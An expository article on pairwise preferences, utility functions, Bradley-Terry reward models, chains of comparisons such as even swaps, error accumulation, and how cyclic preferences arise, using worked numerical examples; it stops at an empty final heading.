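# Pairwise preferences, chains of comparisons, and cycles in learned utility functions

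## What is a pairwise preference, and when does a utility function exist?

A pairwise preference is a ranking of two options by which one an agent would rather have. Economists, psychologists and decision theorists rely heavily on such rankings, mainly because people can supply them. Someone planning a holiday can usually say whether she would rather go to Bangkok or Amsterdam, but she can't say how many units of value Bangkok is worth to her, since she has no list of values to consult. The same is true of people comparing two draft answers from a chatbot.

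A utility function assigns a number to each option so that, in any pair, the preferred option has the higher number. A thousand options make 499,500 pairs, so a thousand numbers would replace 499,500 pairwise answers. But such numbers exist only if the answers are consistent with one another, which answering one question at a time does not guarantee.

### The preference relation

An agent's preference relation describes how she ranks options two at a time. In the usual notation, $A \succ B$ means that she prefers A to B, and $A \sim B$ means that she is indifferent, judging the two equally good. The notation $A \succeq B$ covers both cases and means that she judges A at least as good as B.

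Indifference is easy to confuse with a preference gap, where the agent has not ranked the two options, even as equals. A rough test is to add a small sum of money to one option. If someone is indifferent between two hotels, taking ten euros off the price of one should make her prefer it. If she cannot compare a career in medicine with a career in music, adding ten euros to one will not give her a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some can be resolved in exactly one way once the agent learns more or thinks harder. Others could be resolved in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. The third kind cannot be resolved, because the agent cannot weigh the advantages of the two options against each other. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction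 of the giant panda.

A preference relation is *complete* if it has no gaps, meaning that for any A and B, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$. How plausible this is depends partly on what one takes a preference to be. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, as in the "revealed preference" tradition in economics, completeness follows automatically, because the agent has to pick something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which allows for gaps, and many of them see nothing irrational in having one. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other rules, above all transitivity. This matters when collecting data, because a form with two buttons and no "can't say" option produces a complete record whether or not the people using it have complete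 preferences.

*Transitivity* is the condition that if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and her preferences are transitive, then she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. If she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff instead, her preferences form a *cycle*, a closed chain that leads from Cardiff back to Cardiff. Philosophers disagree about whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but they agree that no utility function can represent them.

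### When the numbers exist

For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents the preference relation exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents this basic result as its first theorem. A utility function $u$ represents the relation if $u(A) \ge u(B)$ exactly when $A \succeq B$.

We can build the function by counting. Let $u(A)$ be the number of options in the set that A is at least as good as, including A itself. If $A \succeq B$, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option counted for B, so $u(A) \geq u(B)$. If $A \succeq B$ is false, then $B \succ A$ by completeness. Every option counted for A is then also counted for B, and B itself is counted for B but not for A, so $u(B) > u(A)$. For the traveller with no cycle, the counts are 3 for Cardiff, 2 for Bangkok and 1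 for Amsterdam.

The other direction is where cycles come in. Suppose $A \succ B$, $B \succ C$ and $C \succ A$. A utility function would need

$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),$$

and so a number greater than itself. No cleverer choice of numbers helps, because "greater than" among real numbers is itself transitive. A set of numbers on a line cannot form a loop.

A cycle can also include indifferences. A standard example has 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so the drinker is indifferent between every cup and its neighbour, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her strict preferences alone contain no cycle, yet no utility function represents her whole preference relation, because the 999 indifferences require all the cups to have equal utility and the strict preference requires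 the first to have higher utility than the last.

Missing preferences are a smaller problem than cycles. A utility function cannot represent a preference as missing, because any two numbers can be compared. But if an incomplete record contains no cycles, including the coffee kind, we can still assign numbers to the options so that the preferred option in each recorded preference gets the higher number. Those numbers also imply rankings that the agent never expressed. In practice almost every record is incomplete, so anyone who learns a utility function from a sample of comparisons is adding such rankings.

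All of these utilities are *ordinal*, meaning that only their order carries information. Utilities of 3 for Cardiff, 2 for Bangkok and 1 for Amsterdam represent the traveller's preferences no better than 1,000, 2 and 1 would. Averaging ordinal utilities therefore makes no sense. For example, a fair coin toss between prizes with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while one between prizes with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now higher than the first's.

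### What lotteries add

To measure the distances between options, we can offer gambles, a method Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. We offer the traveller a choice between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery ticket that pays out Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust $p$ until she is indifferent. If this happens at $p = 3/4$, and we set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, then Bangkok's utility is $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$. The step from Amsterdam up to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok up to Cardiff. This ratio is meaningful because it stays the same on a different scale, such as one with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5.

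The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives four axioms for preferences over lotteries. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, there is a utility function on the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The first two axioms are again completeness and transitivity, now over every lottery that one can form from the outcomes, including lotteries over lotteries. The third, *continuity*, requires that for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. The fourth, *independence*, requires that mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two lotteries never reverses the agent's ranking of them.

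The most famous counterexample to the axioms is the Allais paradox, which concerns independence. In one version, many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so the two preferences together violate independence, although many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with having both.

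The dispute over independence does not matter for cyclic preferences, though. The theorem assumes transitivity over a much larger set of options than before, so adding lotteries cannot remove a cycle among holidays. Lotteries measure how far apart options are for an agent whose preferences already rank them in order.

### From answers to probabilities

So far we have assumed that an agent always gives the same answer to the same question, but real agents are less consistent. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that the same person, shown the same two handwriting samples on different occasions, will sometimes judge one better and sometimes the other. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the samples are in quality. If they are close, the observer will split her verdicts nearly evenly, and if they are far apart, she will hardly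 ever pick the worse one.

This idea is now called a *random utility model*. Each option $i$ has a fixed score $u_i$. Each time the agent considers the option, she perceives $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each option. She chooses the option with the higher perceived score. In the simplest form of Thurstone's model, the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of choosing A over B is $\Phi\big((u_A - u_B)/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

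The version in widest use today is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and its formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It swaps the normal noise for a slightly lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, and the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

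If A's score is 2.2 points above B's, the agent chooses A about 90% of the time, since $1/(1+e^{-2.2}) \approx 0.90$. If the scores are equal, it chooses A 50% of the time. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and users of the model have to set the zero by convention.

Developers who train language models on human feedback fit the same formula. A neural network computes the score from a prompt and a response, and developers train the network so that the formula matches people's choices between pairs of responses. This learned utility function is called a *reward model*, and it can score responses that nobody has compared.

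Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, as are differences between von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, but the two need not agree. Bradley-Terry differences measure how reliably an agent picks one option over another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from her choices between lotteries. Almost everyone offered a choice between 100 dollars and 101 dollars takes the 101, time after time. A Bradley-Terry fit would therefore put a very large gap between the two amounts, but a lottery test would put a tiny one, since hardly anyone would run even a small risk of getting nothing for the extra dollar. Treating Bradley-Terry scores as a measure of how much an agent cares is a further assumption.

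Once preferences are probabilities, transitivity needs restating too. Write $p_{AB}$ for the chance of choosing A over B. *Weak stochastic transitivity* is the condition that if $p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12$ and $p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12$, then $p_{AC} \ge \tfrac12$. It amounts to ordinary transitivity for the relation "chosen at least half the time", so where it holds, the theorem for finite sets applies and some ranking agrees with the more frequent choice in every pair. *Strong stochastic transitivity* starts from the same premises and demands more:

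$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

The reasoning is that A's lead over C includes its lead over B, so A should beat C at least as often as it beats B.

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires her to choose A over C at least half the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 90%. A Bradley-Terry model allows only one value. The odds multiply along the chain, so 9 to 1 times 1.5 to 1 gives 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. If she actually chose A over C 70% of the time, one could still rank the three options sensibly, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores would reproduce all three percentages. Strong stochastic transitivity is a lot to assume about an agent before looking at her choices, and, as Fang and colleagues point out, every model in the broad family based on score differences,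 including Thurstone's, implies it.

### The comparison graph and a three-option example

In a *comparison graph*, each option is a point, and an edge joins two points if the agent has compared them. Scoring all the options on one scale requires the graph to be connected, meaning that a path of comparisons leads from any option to any other. If the graph is in two separate pieces, adding five points to every score in one piece doesn't change the prediction for any pair the agent has compared, so the data can't determine how the pieces compare. Connecting $n$ options takes at least $n - 1$ edges, which for a thousand options is 999 of the 499,500 possible.

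A graph with only those edges contains no loops, so the preferences cannot form a cycle and the data provide no check on consistency. Each further edge closes a loop, around which the answers can be inconsistent. Likewise, a full table of probabilities for $n$ options has $n(n-1)/2$ entries that can vary independently, while the scores supply only $n - 1$ adjustable differences.

Each edge can also have a number that measures how lopsided the choices were. The *margin* of A over B is the share of times the agent chose A minus the share of times she chose B, $p_{AB} - p_{BA}$. It ranges from $-1$ to $1$, is zero for an even split, and changes sign if A and B are swapped.

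Three options are enough to make a loop. The following example is artificial, with round numbers for ease of calculation.

| Pair | First option chosen | Second option chosen | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| B against C | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| C against A | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |

The percentages could describe one person who answered each question many times, or a group whose members answered each question once. Thurstone allowed both readings, but he thought the group reading needed an extra assumption, which he considered safe as long as the group's prejudices weren't split in an unusual way.

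On either reading, the more frequent choices form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, which would require A to be chosen over C at least half the time, when it is chosen only 40% of the time. The strong condition therefore fails too. One of the three majorities is nearly unanimous, but the other two would disappear if one choice in ten went the other way. Scores that matched all three majorities would have to satisfy $u_A > u_B > u_C > u_A$, which is impossible, so any utility function fitted to this table must fail to match the majority on at least one pair.

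## How can a hard comparison be broken into a chain of easier ones?

A comparison is usually hard because the options differ in many respects at once. Someone choosing between two flats may find that one is bigger, while the other is cheaper and closer to work but in worse repair. She would find it easier to say how much extra rent she would pay for ten more square metres if nothing else changed. By answering several such questions and joining up the answers, she can choose between the flats without comparing them as wholes.

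A hard comparison can be broken into smaller questions about imaginary options that lie between the real ones, the separate considerations behind a verdict, or individual features of the options. In each case the answers have to be consistent with one another, and we can state exactly what that requires.

### Changing one thing at a time

The "even swaps" method, which John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1998, changes an option step by step through trades that leave the decision-maker exactly as satisfied as before. Bhattacharjya and Kephart explain it in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* with the example of a manager called Zoe, who has four candidates for one job. Each candidate's experience is in years, and the other scores run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

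| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Diane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Technical skills | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Communication skills | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| References | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Zoe first drops the candidates she can easily rule out. She rules out Diane because Chris scores at least as well on every row. She also rules out Bob, who is one point ahead of Alice on communication but behind her on everything else, because she judges that Alice's other advantages more than make up for that point. Alice and Chris have the same communication score, so Zoe can ignore that row.

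Now she has to make a trade-off, because Alice has more experience and better references but Chris has better technical skills. Zoe asks herself how much experience Alice could lose, in return for a technical score of 4 instead of 3, and still be exactly as attractive a hire. She decides on one year. This creates an imaginary candidate, Alice\*, with five years' experience and scores of 4, 3 and 5. Alice\* is at least as good as Chris on every row and better on two of them, so

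$$\text{Alice} \sim \text{Alice*} \succ \text{Chris},$$

and by transitivity Zoe prefers Alice to Chris.

Zoe had plenty of room for error in the swap. If she had taken four years of experience off Alice instead of one, Alice\* would have had two years, the same as Chris, and would still have won on references. Zoe only has to know her trade-offs well enough to make this one decision, which requires much less than writing down a utility function for all possible candidates.

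Some swaps are impossible. If Alice had six months' experience and Chris had none, even losing all six months might not offset a one-point gain in Alice's technical score. Zoe can then ask instead how much higher Alice's technical score would have to be to make up for losing all her experience. Bhattacharjya and Kephart prove that at least one of the two swaps is always possible, provided that a candidate's value is a sum of separate values for each attribute and that each attribute can vary continuously. The sum is a substantial assumption, because if technical skill were worth more in someone who communicates well, Zoe could not ignore the communication row just because the two scores on it are equal.

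The method is practical for small problems. With five attributes and eight options, Bhattacharjya and Kephart's simulated decision-makers reached a choice in about 14 steps on average, or between 11 and 12 when the software used earlier answers to pick the next question. These totals include eliminations that required no question.

### Splitting a judgement into simple ones

The even swaps method requires each option to be described by a short list of scores, which isn't possible for many choices. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts instead from what he calls *partial preferences*, the rankings people make while thinking, each within a single mental model that leaves out most of the world.

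Armstrong (2019), in *Partial preferences and models*, divides the description of a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which she isn't. If she is wondering whether to walk or run home, the foreground might be how tired she is and whether a friend is waiting. The GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 probe are background. Writing $z$ for the background, a partial preference for running means that

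$$(\text{run}, z) \succ (\text{walk}, z) \quad \text{for every normal value of } z.$$

The word "normal" is needed because the preference might well change if Voyager 2 were about to land on her head.

Armstrong later dropped this definition because it compares only two settings of the foreground and so cannot express a preference such as "more people is better", which ranks a whole series of worlds. In *Toy model piece #4* (2019), he defines a partial preference by a one-to-one map that takes each world to a worse one, for instance by removing one person. Applying the map repeatedly produces a chain of worlds with populations of ten, nine, eight and so on, and any two worlds on the chain have a definite relative utility. The definition also allows a map to lead back to its starting point, forming a cycle of worlds.

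A partial preference is simple if it comes from a single model and a single comparison. Armstrong contrasts this with composite judgements. His example is whether ten firefighters should go into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, given a 10% chance that all ten would die.

Someone might answer at once that no object is worth a human life, or that something millions have worshipped is easily worth ten lives. Either answer would be a simple partial preference. Armstrong weighs several considerations before answering. He doubts that the relic is genuine, but he values it as a medieval artefact and gives weight to the many people who would enjoy it in future. He also considers that the firefighters are probably young, though they have accepted risk as part of their profession. He treats a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death, compares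 that death with the loss of the relic, and concludes that the firefighters should probably stay out. He would change his mind if the risk were lower or the relic more valuable.

Armstrong regards this answer as a collection of partial preferences held together by a reasoning process, which itself reflects preferences about what to consider and how. One step, replacing "a 10% chance of ten deaths" with "one death", closely resembles an even swap. It makes the comparison easier to picture, though still unpleasant. But a fire chief who thought that losing a whole crew was much worse than ten separate deaths would reject the replacement, and might reach a different conclusion while agreeing with Armstrong about everything else. Splitting up a judgement at least shows where two people disagree.

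### Comparing feature by feature

A model can also learn the decomposition from a person's choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) models pairwise choices in two stages. The person first simplifies each feature separately, perhaps by ignoring it or noticing only whether it passes a threshold. She then combines the simplified features by a fixed rule, such as counting how many favour each option, or adding up scores and applying the Bradley-Terry formula.

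Their application is deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. One of their simulated decision-makers gives one point each to the patient who would gain more years of life, any patient with dependents, and any patient who has waited more than six years. Suppose patient X has two dependents, has waited eight years and would gain five years of life, while patient Y has no dependents, has waited three years and would gain twelve. X leads by two points to one. The decision-maker then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference, and so chooses X about 84% of the time.

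Cousins and colleagues also fitted models to the choices of 55 real people in two studies. Their two-stage model correctly predicted about 90% of the choices held back for testing in each study. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, reached 90% and 89%, so the accuracy figures are little evidence that people decide in two stages. The models fitted to individuals are more informative. For one participant, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and extra years of life counted only when the patient had no dependents. A single weight per feature cannot express either pattern. Cousins and colleagues say that user testing is needed to find out whether participants would recognise themselves in such a model.

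Comparing by features is a kind of chain. We can turn patient X into patient Y by changing the dependents, then the waiting time, then the years of life gained, with two imaginary patients in between. If each patient has her own score, the changes in score at each step add up to the difference between X and Y, whatever order we change the features in.

### What a chain saves

Transitivity saves the most comparisons when there are many options to rank. To add a new option to a ranked list, we first compare it with the option in the middle. If the new option wins, then by transitivity it also beats everything in the lower half, so we repeat the process in the upper half. Each answer halves the number of places left, so ten answers are enough to place an option in a list of 999.

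Building a list of a thousand options this way takes at most 8,977 comparisons, which is less than 2% of the 499,500 possible pairs. In general, the number grows like $n \log n$ instead of $n(n-1)/2$. No method that relies on yes-or-no answers can do much better. A thousand options have $1000!$ possible rankings, and since each answer can at best rule out half of those remaining, even an ideal method sometimes needs at least $\log_2(1000!)$ answers, or about 8,530.

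If the agent can also say how strongly she prefers one option to another, 999 comparisons are enough, because we can add up the strengths along a path between any two options.

We can ask fewer questions because we assume that the agent is consistent and infer the answers we don't collect. But a sorting procedure will give a ranking even if she isn't consistent. Suppose her preferences are $A \succ B$, $B \succ C$ and $C \succ A$. If we ask about A and B and then about B and C, we conclude that the order is A, B, C. If we ask about B and C and then about C and A, we conclude that it is B, C, A. Both rankings look complete, and we can't detect the cycle from either one.

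### When every route gives the same answer

To see when a chain can be trusted, write $s(A,B)$ for the strength of the agent's preference for A over B. It is negative if she prefers B, and $s(B,A) = -s(A,B)$. Suppose the comparison graph is connected. A *loop sum* is the total of the strengths as we go once round a closed loop. For three options it is

$$s(A,B) + s(B,C) + s(C,A).$$

All routes between any two options have the same total strength exactly when the strengths around every loop sum to zero. In that case, there is a utility function $u$ such that the strength $s(A,B)$ equals $u(A) - u(B)$ for every compared pair.

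To prove this, we first assume that every loop sum is zero and consider any two routes from A to B. Going out along one and back along the other makes a round trip. Its total is the first route's total minus the second's, because the return journey reverses the signs. If the trip visits some options more than once, it splits into smaller loops, which sum to zero, and stretches walked once in each direction, which cancel. The round trip therefore sums to zero, so the two routes have the same total.

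Now suppose that all routes between the same two options have the same total strength. Pick any option O, give it a utility of 0, and let $u(X)$ be the total strength along any route from X to O. If the agent has compared X and Y, one route from X to O goes to Y first, so $u(X) = s(X,Y) + u(Y)$. Rearranging gives $s(X,Y) = u(X) - u(Y)$, as required.

Finally, suppose that such a $u$ exists. Around a loop, we add $u(A) - u(B)$, then $u(B) - u(C)$, and so on back to A. Each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero, which completes the proof. The choice of starting point only sets the zero of the scale.

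Here are two small cases, with strengths on an arbitrary scale.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Loop sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 2 | 1 | 3 | $2 + 1 - 3 = 0$ |
| Inconsistent | 2 | 1 | 1 | $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ |

In the consistent case, if we set $u(C) = 0$, then $u(B) = 1$, and $u(A) = 3$ whether we go through B or compare A with C directly. In the inconsistent case, $u(A)$ is 3 through B but only 1 directly. This agent still has no cycle, because she prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. We can rank her options, and only the distances between them are in doubt. The loop-sum condition is therefore stricter than the absence of cycles.

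The simulated kidney allocator would fail it too. If three patients differ only in how many years of life they would gain (fifteen, ten and five), the first beats the second by one point, and the second beats the third by one point. But the first also beats the third by only one point, because the rule gives one point to whoever would gain more years, regardless of how many more.

A large graph contains many loops, but we only have to check some of them. We first choose $n - 1$ comparisons that connect all $n$ options without forming a loop, and calculate the utilities from them. Each remaining comparison forms one loop with these. If all of those loops sum to zero, the utilities match every comparison, so every other loop sums to zero too.

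The strengths also have to be on a scale where they can be meaningfully added. Margins are not ideal because they cannot exceed 1, yet two steps of 0.8 would add up to 1.6. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithms of the odds add along a chain. In the three-option example, the odds of 9 to 1, 1.5 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 have natural logarithms of about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the loop sum is about 3.0, far from zero.

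Cousins and colleagues give one argument for expecting strengths to add up on some scale. They assume that the chance of choosing A over C depends only on the chances of choosing A over B and B over C, through some fixed continuous formula. They also assume that the order of presentation doesn't matter, and that for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option that it beats with that probability. They prove that the choice probabilities must then come from differences between the options' scores, with a single score for each option. They describe the first assumption as weaker than assuming a single underlying utility function, which is true of that assumption alone, but the three together imply that such a function exists. Anyone who doubts that a person has one therefore has equal reason to doubt that two of her comparisons always determine the third.

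### When the answers are only yes or no

Often we know only which option in each pair the agent prefers. A finite set of these strict preferences extends to a full ranking exactly when it contains no cycle.

No ranking can agree with a cycle, but if there is no cycle, we can build a ranking from the top. Some option must have nothing preferred to it. Otherwise we could keep moving from each option to one preferred to it, and with finitely many options we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We rank that unbeaten option first, then repeat with the remaining options.

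The comparisons often allow more than one ranking. If all we know is that A and C are both preferred to B, then A, C, B and C, A, B are equally good rankings. Yes-or-no answers show which of two options is better only when every step between them points in the same direction. Knowing the strength of each preference removes this limitation. If A beats B by 2 and C beats B by 1, then A should beat C by 1. This is why Zoe had to ask how many years of experience a technical point was worth. If she had decided only that the point was worth *some* experience, she couldn't have constructed a candidate exactly as good as Alice.

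### How errors build up

So far we have assumed that the agent answers each question accurately. Suppose instead that each answer is right 95% of the time and that mistakes are independent. The chance that all the answers in a ten-step chain are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

To be 95% sure of the whole chain, we would need each step to be right about 99.5% of the time. The conclusion is somewhat more likely to be right than the whole chain, since A may well be better than K even if one of the steps between them is wrong, but in that case the chain would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

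Errors in strength accumulate more slowly because some of them cancel. If each measured strength has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variances add, so the total over $k$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. Ten steps therefore give about 3.2 times the error of one.

How much the accumulated error matters depends on how the true strengths add up. If each of ten steps favours A by 1 point, with an error of 1 point per step, the total is 10 with an error of 3.2, and (for normally distributed errors) the chain will almost always favour A. But comparisons are often hard because large advantages on each side nearly cancel. If the ten true strengths add up to just 1 point in A's favour, with the same error per step, the chain favours A only about 62% of the time. A direct comparison with an error of 2 points would favour A about 69% of the time. Breaking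 up a comparison therefore helps only if the steps are much easier than the original question.

Errors that all lean the same way are worse, since they grow in proportion to the length of the chain. A bias of half a point per step adds up to 5 points after ten steps. Something like this happens in even swaps. In theory, the order of the swaps shouldn't affect the choice, but *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) reports an experiment in which different sequences systematically led people to different choices. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen attribute this to an accumulation of biases in the individual swaps. A master's thesis that Hämäläinen supervised, *Path Dependency in the Even Swaps Method*, reports the same pattern, but it is weak independent confirmation because it comes from the same group.

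A chain of comparisons gives no sign that bias is building up along it, but comparing the last attribute with the first can reveal the problem. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen's *Path Dependence in Operational Research* (2016) gives a numerical example in which three attributes matter equally to someone, but a bias doubles the apparent weight of whichever attribute she uses as the reference. She judges the first attribute twice as important as the second, and the second twice as important as the third, so the chain gives weights of 4 : 2 : 1. When she then compares the first with the third, using the third as the reference, she judges the third twice as important, although the chain implies that it is a quarter as important. Estimating the weights from all three answers gives 1 : 1 : 1, which is correct. The errors cancel because the bias is equally large at every step and favours each attribute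 once. With unequal biases, the extra comparison would still reveal a problem, but the estimate could be wrong.

In *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin used simulations to estimate how often such biases change the final choice. They gave simulated decision-makers biases of various sizes, added random mistakes in half of the settings, and compared their choices with those of an unbiased process. A standard version of even swaps gave the same choice as the unbiased process in 86% of cases, and the best modified version did so in 98%. The modified version measures trade-offs in terms of an extra attribute on which all the options start out equal, and makes them relative to an imaginary middling option. After eliminating some of the options, it restarts from the original descriptions, which discards the accumulated error. It takes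 about twice as many swaps as the standard version.

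## How can reasonable steps add up to a cycle?

Mistakes and bias can make a chain of comparisons inconsistent, but an agent who makes no mistakes can also have cyclic preferences. She may apply the same sensible rule correctly to every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when her rule works on the differences between two options, because then she never gives an option a score that she carries over to the next comparison.

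### Counting criteria

Suppose someone is choosing between three flats. She cares about size, rent and commuting time, and she picks whichever flat is better on more of these criteria.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 m² | 70 m² | 60 m² |
| Monthly rent | €1,100 | €900 | €1,000 |
| Commute | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

Suppose a renter compares flats on size, rent and commute, and prefers whichever flat is better on two of the three. Flat A beats B on size and commute, B beats C on size and rent, and C beats A on rent and commute. Her preferences form a cycle, even though her ranking on each criterion is consistent.

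The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century. If one voter cares only about size, she ranks the flats A, B, C. A second, who cares only about rent, ranks them B, C, A, and a third, who cares only about commuting, ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling comparisons from many people can therefore produce a cycle even if no one person's preferences contain one.

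A person with a transitive ranking can give at most two of the three answers "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if everyone's ranking is transitive, the percentages of people giving each answer add up to at most 200. In the three-option example, they are 90, 60 and 60, which add up to 210. If the same people answered all three questions, at least one in ten of them must have given all three answers, which form a cycle, so disagreement between people cannot fully explain the result.

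### Ignoring small differences

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who thinks intelligence matters far more than experience. She knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, so she chooses the candidate with the higher score only if the gap is more than 3 points. Otherwise, she chooses the more experienced one. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Ben 123 and four years, and Cara 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cara because of their experience, but she prefers Cara to Ann because their scores differ by 6 points.

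Tversky calls this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. "Lexicographic" means that one attribute has priority and the next only breaks ties, as in alphabetical order. In a semiorder, differences below some threshold count as ties. Making the steps smaller lengthens the cycle but does not prevent it. If each candidate's IQ were one point higher than the last, the cycle would need five candidates.

Tversky built experiments around this rule, and some of his participants did choose in cycles. But he also showed that an agent can have cyclic preferences without ignoring anything. In his *additive difference model*, she compares two options attribute by attribute, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. She prefers $x$ to $y$ when

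$$\sum_i \varphi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0.$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is the value of $x$ on attribute $i$, and $\varphi_i$ is an increasing function that turns a difference into a weight. An advantage of $\delta$ counts equally whether $x$ or $y$ has it, so $\varphi_i(-\delta) = -\varphi_i(\delta)$.

To see how the shape of $\varphi$ matters, suppose that the flat-hunter values each extra square metre and each minute saved on the commute at €10 a month. Flat A is then better than B by €100 on size and €100 on commute, and worse by €200 on rent. B likewise has two €100 advantages over C and one €200 disadvantage, and so does C over A.

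| How she weighs a difference | A against B | Her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | $100 + 100 - 200 = 0$ | Indifferent between all three |
| By its square root | $10 + 10 - 14.1 = 5.9$ | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| By its square | $10{,}000 + 10{,}000 - 40{,}000 = -20{,}000$ | B over A, C over B, A over C |

The square-root rule favours the flat with more advantages, as counting does, while the squaring rule favours the flat with the biggest single advantage. Both rules use all the figures and produce a cycle, but in opposite directions.

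Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, additive-difference preferences are transitive if and only if every $\varphi_i$ is linear, meaning that the weight is proportional to the difference. The agent's preferences are then the same as if it added up a score for each flat and compared the totals. If any of the functions is curved, some of the possible options violate transitivity. With only two attributes, preferences can also be transitive when both functions are curved, provided that the functions are the same apart from a change of unit. The agent's preference then depends on whether $\varphi(t\delta_1) + \varphi(\delta_2)$ is positive, which happens exactly when $t\delta_1 > -\delta_2$, so the curvature doesn't affect the preference.

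People have good reasons to compare options one attribute at a time. Comparing two rents is easier than working out what a whole flat is worth, and if one flat is slightly better in every respect, this method shows it at once. Tversky also thought that how options are presented affects how people compare them. Voters are more likely to judge candidates as wholes when each candidate sets out a full programme in turn, and to compare them issue by issue when the candidates debate one issue at a time.

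### Indifference and missing preferences

Someone may be indifferent between 7 and 8 grams of sugar in her coffee, and between 8 and 9 grams, but prefer 9 grams to 7. Her strict preferences do not form a cycle, but paying her a cent for each gram she gives up can create one. She now prefers 8 grams and one cent to 9 grams, and 7 grams and two cents to 8 grams and one cent. If the two extra grams are worth more to her than two cents, she also prefers 9 grams to 7 grams and two cents, which completes the cycle.

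A lack of preference doesn't carry along a chain either. In *Hedonic value*, the philosopher Stuart Rachels (1998) supposes he is indifferent between tasting french toast and tasting grits and eggs he cooked himself. His mother's grits and eggs taste better than his own, yet they might not taste better than the french toast. If the toast and his own grits and eggs were exactly equal in value, in the way numbers can be equal, any improvement to the grits and eggs should make them better than the toast.

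Rachels suggests that the experiences might still be equally valuable because they feel so different, and that if so, we can't consistently assign numbers to them. Many philosophers instead use examples like this, in what are called *small-improvement arguments*, to conclude that the original options were never equal and that neither was better. On both views, if someone has no preference between the toast and each plate of grits and eggs, we can't infer how the two plates compare.

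A form that allows no ties can make this look like a cycle. Suppose he always picks his mother's grits and eggs over his own, but tosses a coin whenever french toast is one of the options. A quarter of the time, he will pick his own over the toast and the toast over his mother's. The record will then show a cycle of strict preferences, although he has only one strict preference.

### Comparing with what might have been

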